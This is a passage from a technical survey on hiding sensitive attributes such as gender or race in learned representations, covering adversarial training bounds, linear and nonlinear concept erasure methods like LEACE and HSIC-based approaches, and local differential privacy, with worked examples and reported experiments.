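When the groups are the same size, the best attacker's accuracy is (1 + Adv)/2. In the hair example, the attacker's accuracy and the hair classifier's average error must therefore add up to at least 70%. If the attacker is right 60% of the time, the classifier must be wrong at least 10% of the time. If the classifier is always right, the attacker reaches at least 70%, the accuracy anyone could get from hair colour alone. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends measuring attribute leaks by how much the features improve on such guesses.

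Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, a gap of 0.197. They measured the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, which can replace Adv in the bound. The last column subtracts this difference from 0.197:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions | Minimum sum under the bound |
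|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The errors are far above the minimum throughout, mostly because census data don't determine income. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased their sum by 0.065, while the minimum rose by only 0.004. Nearly all of the extra error was therefore avoidable and not due to a fundamental trade-off.

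The bound need not apply to fairness standards that don't require independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier satisfies accuracy parity (equal error rates for both groups) even when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon also prove that group-independent features bring the error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In their census test, however, the gap between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 percentage points without an adversary to 11.2 with the adversary at its highest weight.

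### A minimum error for every attacker

The base-rate bound limits how well a private encoder can serve the task. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a guarantee in the user's favour. Let H be the conditional entropy H(S|Z), the uncertainty in bits about a two-valued attribute that remains once the features are known. Any attacker's error rate is then at least:

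H / (2 log₂(6/H))

If H is 0.9 bits, every attacker is wrong at least 16.4% of the time, whatever network or training data it uses.

When the attribute has only two possible values, anyone who knows the attacker's guess and whether it is wrong also knows the attribute. The remaining uncertainty about the attribute, H, therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. For an error rate e, that uncertainty is at most h(e), the entropy of an event with probability e, so h(e) must be at least H. The formula is a simpler but looser version of this condition. For H = 0.9, solving h(e) = 0.9 gives a minimum error of 31.6%, almost twice the formula's figure. At H = 1, where the features reveal nothing and every attacker is wrong half the time, the formula gives a minimum of only 19.3%.

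The guarantee assumes that the attacker has no other information about the attribute. A name attached to the photo could reveal gender even if the features don't. The guarantee is also an average, so a high H doesn't mean that everyone is protected. If the features reveal gender with certainty for 10% of people and reveal nothing about the rest, H is still 0.9 bits for a balanced attribute.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses the same entropy to guarantee a limit on how much the rate of positive decisions can differ between groups, for any decision based on the features.

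### The adversary's loss is a bound in the wrong direction

To use either guarantee, a developer needs to know that H is at least some value. A training adversary's loss cannot establish this, because the loss equals H plus a penalty for the adversary's own mistakes:

H ≤ L_adv

A loss of 0.9 bits shows that at most 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain. The true value could be 0.9, 0.3 or zero.

In the earlier example with a squared cue, an attacker who squares the feature is never wrong. The logistic regression's loss is 1 bit, and putting that loss into the formula would wrongly suggest that every attacker has an error rate of at least 19.3%.

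Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure of finding the true entropy for a neural network, so they use the loss of the best adversary they trained instead. They conclude that the guarantees are valid because, in tests on census records and faces, the attackers' errors exceeded the resulting minimum for every representation-learning method. This is weak evidence, since a well-calibrated adversary always makes at least as many errors as the formula gives for its own loss, even if a better attacker could recover much more.

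Proving a lower bound on H requires knowing how the encoder works, as in the earlier example of a single noisy feature.

### Robustness as a third goal

A service may also want its encoder to withstand adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, derive bounds that connect this robustness with privacy and accuracy. Their bound on accuracy is:

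Err ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − 2RC · Adv

Here R is the maximum length of a feature vector, and C limits how quickly the task classifier's output can change with the features. A second version has the error under attack on the left-hand side and measures Adv on the features of altered inputs.

The paper defines Err as the overall error rate, but the proof supports the bound only for the sum of the two groups' error rates. With groups of equal size, base rates of 70% and 30%, and no leakage, the bound as printed would require an overall error of at least 40%, yet the encoder described earlier, which misreports a fifth of each group, has an overall error of 20%.

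Even when corrected, the accuracy bound is never stricter than Zhao and Gordon's, because 2RC is at least 1. A classifier that outputs "yes" for one feature vector and "no" for another must change its output by 1 over a distance of at most 2R. Zhao and Gordon's bound also covers errors under attack, since an attacker who alters the input can only add mistakes. Another bound in the paper relates robustness to how much information the features lose when the input changes, but the minimum error it gives is never above zero.

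The theory therefore shows that privacy conflicts with both standard and robust accuracy when the attribute is correlated with the task. It doesn't establish a separate conflict between privacy and robustness, and neither do the experiments. On CelebA, with gray hair as the task, the accuracy of inferring gender fell from 81% to 57% as Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on privacy from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy on gray hair fell from 91% to 81% without an attack and from 87% to 71% under attack. But they also cut the weight on robustness from 0.5 to 0.05, which could by itself explain why accuracy fell more under attack.

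### Hiding everything except the answer

These bounds apply to one named attribute and imply no loss of task performance when that attribute is unrelated to the task. Stadler and colleagues analyse a stronger requirement, that the features reveal only the task label. This resembles the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs.

They accept that the features will reveal whatever the label Y itself gives away, and limit only what the features add. An encoder satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S that depends on the photo and the label:

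Pr[guess S from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S from Y] ≤ 2^γ

Both probabilities are for the best possible guess. At γ = 0, the features are worthless to anyone who already knows the label.

Stadler and colleagues prove that such an encoder's utility cannot exceed γ. They measure utility either as mutual information or as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the task classifier's accuracy to that of a blind guess. If the features raise accuracy on hair colour from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, they must also improve an attacker's guesses about some attribute by at least that factor.

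The theorem assumes that the sets of possible inputs and labels are finite, that the encoder receives the input but not the label, and that every label has a nonzero probability for every input. Stadler and colleagues consider the last assumption realistic when labels contain errors or depend on opinion, such as whether someone in a photo is smiling. If the input determines the label exactly, the theorem doesn't apply, and an encoder can satisfy the principle perfectly by sending only the label.

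A small example shows what kind of attribute must leak. Suppose there are only two photos, A and B, equally common. Raters label A as black-haired 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The encoder sends "A" or "B", which is also the best prediction of hair colour. Each record also has a code, which is a random number from 1 to 9 if the label is the usual one for that photo, and 10 otherwise. Given only the label, all ten codes are equally likely, so a guess is right 10% of the time. Someone who also has the features can tell whether the label is unusual, and so guesses right 20% of the time. The features double the success rate on the code, while they raise accuracy on hair colour from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

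In this example, the encoder sends only a yes-or-no prediction and still violates the principle, but nobody would be harmed if the code leaked. The attributes in the paper's proof are similarly artificial, so the theorem doesn't imply that features useful for recognising hair must reveal race or gender.

### Which attributes leaked in practice

Stadler and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ordinary attributes. They chose 12 attributes from LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs, and used each in turn as the task. The attacker had the features and the true task label, and trained on a separate fifth of the photographs. For every task, the features improved the attacker's guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than they improved predictions of the task.

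For each task, the researchers then used gradient reversal to suppress the attribute that had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but another attribute's leakage always exceeded the gain on the task. Suppressing one attribute increased the leakage of another, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. The pattern also held for features from other layers of the network and on Texas hospital records.

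They also tested Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy objective on census data, where the task was to predict income. For two of the four sensitive attributes (age, education, race and sex), the attacker's gain exceeded the task's.

This comparison depends heavily on how easy each attribute is to guess. The census counts in Zhao and colleagues' paper imply that always answering "under $50,000" is right 75% of the time, so features that predict income with 85% accuracy improve on a blind guess by a factor of only 1.13. Someone who knows a person's income can correctly guess whether that person is over 35 about 59% of the time, so features that raise this to 67% leak as much about age as they gain for the task. A leak can therefore exceed the task gain and still be quite modest.

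### One attribute or all of them

A defender may care about only one attribute. An app that promises to hide gender doesn't break that promise if its features reveal more about pale skin. Zhao and colleagues define their goal as protecting specific attributes chosen in advance. Stadler and colleagues agree that training can sometimes limit the leakage of a single attribute, but they object to earlier papers that proposed learned features as a way to reveal nothing beyond the task.

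The two positions are compatible, and which one is relevant depends on what a service tells its users. A service that makes a promise only about gender needs to test for gender, and the least-privilege theorem doesn't prevent it from keeping that promise. If the theorem's assumptions hold, however, no service with a useful encoder can keep a promise that its features are useless for any other purpose.

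The narrower goal requires the defender to know in advance which attributes matter, a weakness that Song and Shmatikov's experiments exposed. If gradient reversal against one attribute makes another easier to recover, a developer who tests only the first will not notice. Stadler and colleagues suggest that future work could limit the principle to attributes that an attacker can identify efficiently. This might exclude artificial attributes like the code and allow more useful features.

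### A classifier can point to the wrong features

Correlation also makes removal harder for the many methods that train a classifier to predict the attribute and then remove whatever features it uses, though this isn't a limit on every encoder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier may use task features even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

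The reason is that training tends to favour a large margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Suppose the representation has one feature h for black hair and another, g, for gender:

| Group | h | g | h + g | Hair feature after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with black hair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Women without black hair | −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Men without black hair | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
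| Men with black hair | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

A classifier that uses only g and one that uses h + g both identify gender every time, but their margins are 1 and 1.41, so training will select the second.

Null-space projection, a common removal method, deletes the direction that the classifier uses. Deleting h + g reduces the hair feature to (h − g)/2. Women with black hair and men without it then have identical features, so their hair colour is lost. In the other two groups, the sign of the feature still reveals gender. A second round of removal would delete this remaining cue, leaving zeros for everyone. Deleting g alone would have hidden gender and left the hair feature h intact.

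Kumar and colleagues also analyse adversarial training for a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder. They prove that a layer mixing in the attribute can have a larger task margin than a clean one, while the adversary is equally accurate on both. Under further conditions on the examples closest to the boundary, the mixed layer also scores better on the full adversarial objective.

They tested both methods on text. The tasks included detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the attribute to remove, and two of the Twitter tasks that Elazar and Goldberg used. In one set of tests, they started with classifiers that already ignored the attribute, because every training example had the same value for it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. When task and attribute were correlated, null-space projection eventually reduced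 accuracy at detecting contradictions to chance and accuracy on both Twitter tasks to below 60%.

Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words while ignoring sentence length. When its accuracy began to fall, changing sentence length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began.

Adversarial training made a clean contradiction classifier increasingly dependent on negation words. When Kumar and colleagues instead trained classifiers with an adversary from the start, the classifiers' dependence on the sensitive attribute fell somewhat on the contradiction task but not significantly on the other three tasks.

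A classifier's dependence on the attribute can be measured on examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If a clean classifier is right about 90% of these and the tested one about 72%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 72/90, or 0.2. This score is more informative than the adversary's accuracy. When the task label alone is enough to guess the attribute 70% of the time, the adversary will reach about 70% accuracy even after perfect removal, but 70% accuracy doesn't prove that the removal was perfect.

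The spuriousness score is useful for fairness but cannot support a privacy claim, because an attacker can use features that the task classifier ignores.

The proofs assume a fixed encoder and simple classifiers, although the experiments did not. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method guided by such a classifier will fail in similar ways. As one alternative, they suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute and requiring the same features for both. This works only to the extent that the pairs cover the ways the attribute can appear. Balancing the training data can also weaken the misleading correlation, but Zhao and Gordon's bound still applies if base rates differ among the people who later use the system.

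## Removing the attribute without a trained adversary

Some methods measure how the features depend on the sensitive attribute and remove that dependence directly, instead of training an adversary network. This avoids most of the instability of training two networks against each other. These methods usually modify the output of an already trained network, such as a language model, so they act as an extra last layer of the encoder. The protection depends on which attackers the measure of dependence covers and on what the proof assumes.

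### Deleting one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, the method that Kumar and colleagues later criticised for deleting task features. If w contains the weights of a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, one round makes this change to the features x:

x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w

The method then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process until linear classifiers predict the attribute no better than chance. One round is usually not enough, because information about the attribute can be spread across several directions.

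Suppose women average (1, 1) on two features and men average (−1, −1). Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best classifier gives the first feature four times the weight of the noisier second one and is right 86.8% of the time. Deleting the direction it uses lowers the best attacker's accuracy only to 64.5%, because the groups' averages still differ along the remaining direction. A second round deletes that direction too, along with any other information the features contained.

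Real networks lose information in the same way. *LEACE* (2023) applied 20 rounds of removal to vectors from BERT, a language model, to erase information about parts of speech such as noun and verb. This deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) searches for all the directions at once. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor, which tries to recover the attribute, and a linear transformation of limited rank, which tries to prevent this:

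max over P, min over A: L_adv(A(Px), s)

R-LACE still trains an adversary, though a linear one. Its projection P may delete at most a fixed number of directions, which preserves most of the other information in the representation.

### Equal averages

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula. It relies on a theorem in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every group has the same average feature vector. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses of the separate predictions. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the share of wrong answers is not.

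Replacing each person's features with their group's average cannot increase any linear predictor's average loss, because the loss is convex. If the groups' averages are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so its original loss was no lower than that of a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to lower its cross-entropy.

LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

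1. Transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable.
2. Delete the directions that correlate with the attribute.
3. Undo the first step.

For an attribute with two values, the result is:

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·δ] δ,  where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example with two features, δ is (2, 2) and w is proportional to (4, 1). LEACE moves both groups' averages to (0, 0) and keeps one of the two dimensions. The groups then have identical distributions, so no attacker can tell them apart. This stronger result holds only because both groups follow bell curves of the same shape.

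Deleting δ with an ordinary projection would also equalise the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) did this and found that one projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection, while disturbing the other information less. No linear eraser with the same guarantee as LEACE changes the features less than LEACE does. In the example, the average squared change is 3.6 with LEACE and 4.5 with the ordinary projection.

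*LEACE* compared the methods on BERT vectors of short biographies, with gender as the sensitive attribute and profession as the task. Only LEACE reduced a logistic regression to chance at predicting gender with a small change to the vectors, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. After erasure, accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

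The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues show that on new data a difference between the averages remains, and that its squared size grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of examples. They also point out the common mistake of testing the eraser with a logistic regression trained on the same data. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction, which provides no evidence about new patients.

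Equal averages across the whole population can also leave a difference among people with the same task label. In He and colleagues' hospital data, 88% of the X-rays with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, an attack that used only the features was worse at predicting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis. Yet the features could still be used to predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE, the researchers' variant, equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost on the diagnosis under LEACE, and it leaked a similar amount about the tube within each diagnosis.

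### Four points that defeat a linear predictor

Suppose group 0 has features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group 1 has features (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the features unchanged. No linear predictor of the group can get a cross-entropy below 0.69, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so an attacker who multiplies them can identify the group every time.

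An attacker who chooses a linear rule to minimize the number of mistakes can also beat guessing here. The rule that assigns a person to group 0 only when the coordinates add up to more than 1 classifies three of the four points correctly. This is consistent with the theorem because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss, but it means the guarantee covers fewer linear attackers than the phrase "linear erasure" suggests.

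One remedy is to add the product as a third feature and apply linear erasure to all three. Kernel methods extend this idea to very large sets of nonlinear features. However, an attacker can choose different features, and *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel have not generalised well to others.

### A whole class of attackers in one formula

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by searching over smooth functions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the search as follows. One function, f, turns the features into a number, and another, g, does the same for the attribute. The search looks for the pair whose outputs vary together most:

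max over f, g: Cov(f(Z), g(S))

A limit on the size of both functions keeps them smooth. Without it, the search could always find a complicated function that fits the accidents of a finite sample. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances of the best pair, the next-best independent pair and so on. No network has to learn these functions, because the sum has a closed form. For n examples, the estimate is:

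HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

K contains the similarity of each pair of feature vectors, L contains the similarity of each pair of attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The usual similarity measure for features is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones.

For the four points, let 2σ² be 4, and let L be 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.568 within a group, counting each point's similarity to itself, and 0.368 between groups. With two equal groups, HSIC is a quarter of the difference, or 0.05. If similarity were measured by the dot product, both averages and HSIC would be zero, because that version detects only linear dependence.

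With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero for the whole population only if the features and the attribute are independent, in which case no attacker could do better than guessing. But an attacker can still succeed when HSIC is small. Dividing the coordinates of the four points by ten lowers HSIC from 0.05 to about 0.00001, yet the sign of the product still reveals the group every time. To prevent an encoder from lowering HSIC just by shrinking the features, Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder described below scale every feature vector to the same length before computing HSIC.

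A smooth kernel can also miss fine-grained differences between groups. Suppose a feature lies between 0 and 1, and the groups occupy a thousand alternating stripes of that range. A Gaussian kernel much wider than a stripe hardly distinguishes the groups, but an attacker who knows the pattern can identify everyone's group.

### Obliviator's repeated rounds

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small encoders to lower HSIC. Each round has an encoder step and a step that an eigenvalue calculation solves exactly:

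```
X_1 = X                        # features from the finished language model
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...:

    # step 1: train a small encoder E_i, with Z = E_i(X_i)
    change E_i to lower
        HSIC(Z, S) − a·HSIC(Z, X) − b·HSIC(Z, X_i) − c·HSIC(Z, Y)

    # step 2: keep E_i fixed and solve for functions of Z
    find the smooth functions of Z that vary most with X, X_i and Y,
        using only functions that have no covariance with S
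    X_(i+1) = the values of these functions

    stop when newly trained attackers are close to chance
```

The first term in step 1 removes the attribute. The other terms preserve information about the original features, the current round's input and the task labels Y. If labels are unavailable, the method drops the terms that contain Y.

HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number, so an encoder can discard a weak but useful signal with little effect on its objective. Step 2 strengthens such signals between rounds, which makes the next encoder more likely to keep them. When Akbari and colleagues tried to do everything with a single encoder, accuracy on both gender and profession fell, levelled off and began to oscillate before the gender information was gone.

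They tested Obliviator on biographies and on the sentiment and mention tasks from Twitter. The leak was the best score among ten attackers: three neural networks with different random starts, and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, at seven settings. Obliviator reached approximately chance level on every task. On BERT features fine-tuned for the task, the best rival method stopped well short of this:

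| Task | Sensitive attribute | Best rival's distance from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 12 points |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 13 points |
| Profession in a biography | Gender | 14 points |

The competing methods included null-space projection and a method that trains an adversary. On BERT features without fine-tuning, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points.

Erasure reduced task accuracy more when the sensitive attribute was correlated with the task. On balanced tweets, reducing the attackers' accuracy on race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

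Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure. Training may stop at a poor solution, and the method estimates HSIC from a sample, using a few thousand random wave-shaped functions to approximate the kernel. The theorem about zero HSIC doesn't cover either source of error.

### Matching the groups' distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection after which the groups' features have the same distribution, not merely the same average. They measure the remaining difference by the maximum mean discrepancy:

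MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 · average similarity between the groups

For the four points, this is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368, or 0.40. For an attribute with two values, HSIC and MMD² differ only by a constant factor that depends on the group sizes, so they cover and miss the same attackers.

Their method, LEOPARD, learns which dimensions to delete. It could hide the group in the four-point example by deleting the second coordinate, since the first is equally often 1 and −1 in both groups. This would also remove any useful information in the second coordinate. The main limitation of a projection is that it cannot rewrite a coordinate that contains both wanted and unwanted information.

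LEOPARD works better after a first pass with LEACE, because matching whole distributions can leave a small difference between their averages, which a linear classifier detects. On biographies, this combination lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance was 53.5%, but it also lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. It kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. On tweets, an earlier method called KRaM hid race better and preserved more information about sentiment.

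### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

An encoder has no need to store the attribute if the network that reconstructs the input already knows it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use this idea to preserve information without choosing a task in advance. Their encoder E produces a code Z from a language model's features X. A decoder D then reconstructs X from the code and the true attribute value S. The loss has two terms:

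average ‖X − D(E(X), S)‖² + λ · HSIC(E(X), S)

The first term rewards keeping all the information the decoder needs other than the attribute, and the second penalises keeping the attribute. Both networks minimise the same loss, so neither is trained against the other. After training, the developers release only the code.

The accompanying theorem assumes that X is a combination of S and some other information U, that both can be recovered from X, and that U is independent of S. Suppose the decoder's reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute. Then:

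I(X;Z) = H(X|S) = H(U)

The code therefore contains as much information about X as any code computed from X alone can without revealing S. The proof uses the identity I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), which holds when Z is computed from X and is independent of S. The last term is zero if the decoder can recover X.

The theorem is more informative about utility than about privacy. It assumes that the code is independent of the attribute, which is already enough to defeat every attacker, and shows that no other information had to be lost. It doesn't show that training produces such a code, and Simai and colleagues explicitly exclude the training procedure from the guarantee.

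A U that meets both conditions of the theorem can still be useless to the server and reveal the attribute when combined with other information. Suppose again that 70% of women and 30% of men have black hair, and that there are equally many of each. An encoder could send one bit that records whether a person's hair colour is the more common one for their gender. This is true of 70% of both groups, so the bit is independent of gender. A decoder that is also given the gender can recover the hair colour, so both conditions hold with this bit as U. But the server isn't given the gender, and half of the people with each value of the bit have black hair, so the server can't infer anything about hair colour from the bit. Anyone who can see a person's hair can also use the bit to work out their gender. He et al. use a similar example to show that features can be fully independent of an attribute and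 still reveal it to someone who knows the task label.

In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made one of three numbers in U dependent on the attribute. A neural-network attacker performed at about chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the code lost information about that number but kept nearly all the information about the other two. In this small synthetic problem, moderate violations of the assumption therefore reduced utility without an obvious loss of privacy.

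They also compared the autoencoder with Obliviator on biographies, at similar levels of leakage. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. The last column covers Obliviator's versions with and without profession labels:

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, autoencoder | Accuracy on profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
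| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserved more information about profession in every case, although it never used profession labels. The figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. On LLaMA, the attacker still exceeded chance by about nine points.

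### Noise that limits every attacker

Local differential privacy provides a guarantee that needs no test against attackers. The user's device adds random noise before it sends anything. If M(x) is the noisy output for input x, the following must hold for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O:

Pr[M(x) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) in O]

A small ε means that every input could have produced the same output with nearly the same probability. Observing the output can then multiply the odds of any guess about the input by at most e^ε. This holds for any network, any amount of training data and any knowledge of the method. If the sensitive attribute has two equally common values, no attacker can be right more often than:

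e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0.405, the limit is 60%. An attacker who was already 70% sure of someone's gender from other sources could become at most 78% sure.

The same limit applies to the intended task. If half of the users have black hair, a server that receives outputs with ε = 0.405 cannot tell whether a user has black hair with more than 60% accuracy. The definition applies equally to every difference between two photos, so it cannot hide gender while leaving hair colour visible, as adversarial removal and concept erasure try to do.

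Larger representations need more noise under a standard mechanism, which limits each feature to the range from −1 to 1 and adds noise in proportion to the total possible change. For the 304,128 features in Li and colleagues' system, the noise in each one would have a scale of about 600,000 at ε = 1. Sending fewer features would reduce the noise, but no mechanism can exceed the limit on accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with each fresh output for the same photo, because the values of ε add up. Five such outputs, each at ε = 0.405, raise the limit from 60% to 88%.

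This kind of noise is better suited to statistics about many people. If 10,000 users each report whether they have black hair, answering truthfully 60% of the time and falsely otherwise, a company can estimate the share with black hair with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points while learning little about any individual.

### Attackers that the tests could have missed

LEACE prevents linear predictors with a convex loss from recovering the attribute on the data used to fit it. The nonlinear methods would stop every attacker if they made the representation exactly independent of the attribute, but developers can only test for this with finite samples and attackers of their choice. In several cases, the choice of attacker changed the result.

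Akbari and colleagues tested a single encoder with four hidden layers. Their neural-network attackers scored at chance, while an SVM recovered the attribute about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, so the information had been there and the networks had failed to learn it.

Simai and colleagues tested their codes for the mention task with three further kinds of attacker. A neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, with 57.3%. Chance was 50.1%. The differences are modest, but the nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three, was the most accurate.

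They also tested for dependence without training a classifier. A permutation test shuffles the attribute labels many times and checks whether the true labels give an unusually high HSIC. If the code were independent of race, about one test in 20 would detect dependence by accident. The table shows how many of 20 tests did so:

| Task | 1,000 examples per test | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
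| Mention | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The codes were therefore not independent of race, and the evidence became clearer with more data. A developer who had only 1,000 examples could have concluded that no dependence remained, although all 20 tests on the original BERT features detected dependence with that many examples. Detecting a dependence doesn't mean that an attacker can identify many people's race.

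Knowing the method can also help the attacker. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues tested an existing technique that shifts and rescales a language model's vectors to make them less toxic. It lowered the accuracy of newly trained classifiers at recognising toxic prompts from 86.8% to 71.3%. But the transformation was reversible, so it removed no information, and classifiers trained after the researchers reversed it reached 84.9%. The autoencoder's code is smaller than its input, so an attacker cannot reverse it this way.

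*LEACE* conjectures that protecting features against every nonlinear attacker without damaging other information is computationally intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. For example, features could contain an attribute in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect but anyone with the key could read, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce encryption. Replacing the training adversary with a formula makes erasure more stable and often preserves more useful information, but a developer who uses a nonlinear method still has to train new attackers of several kinds on the finished features.
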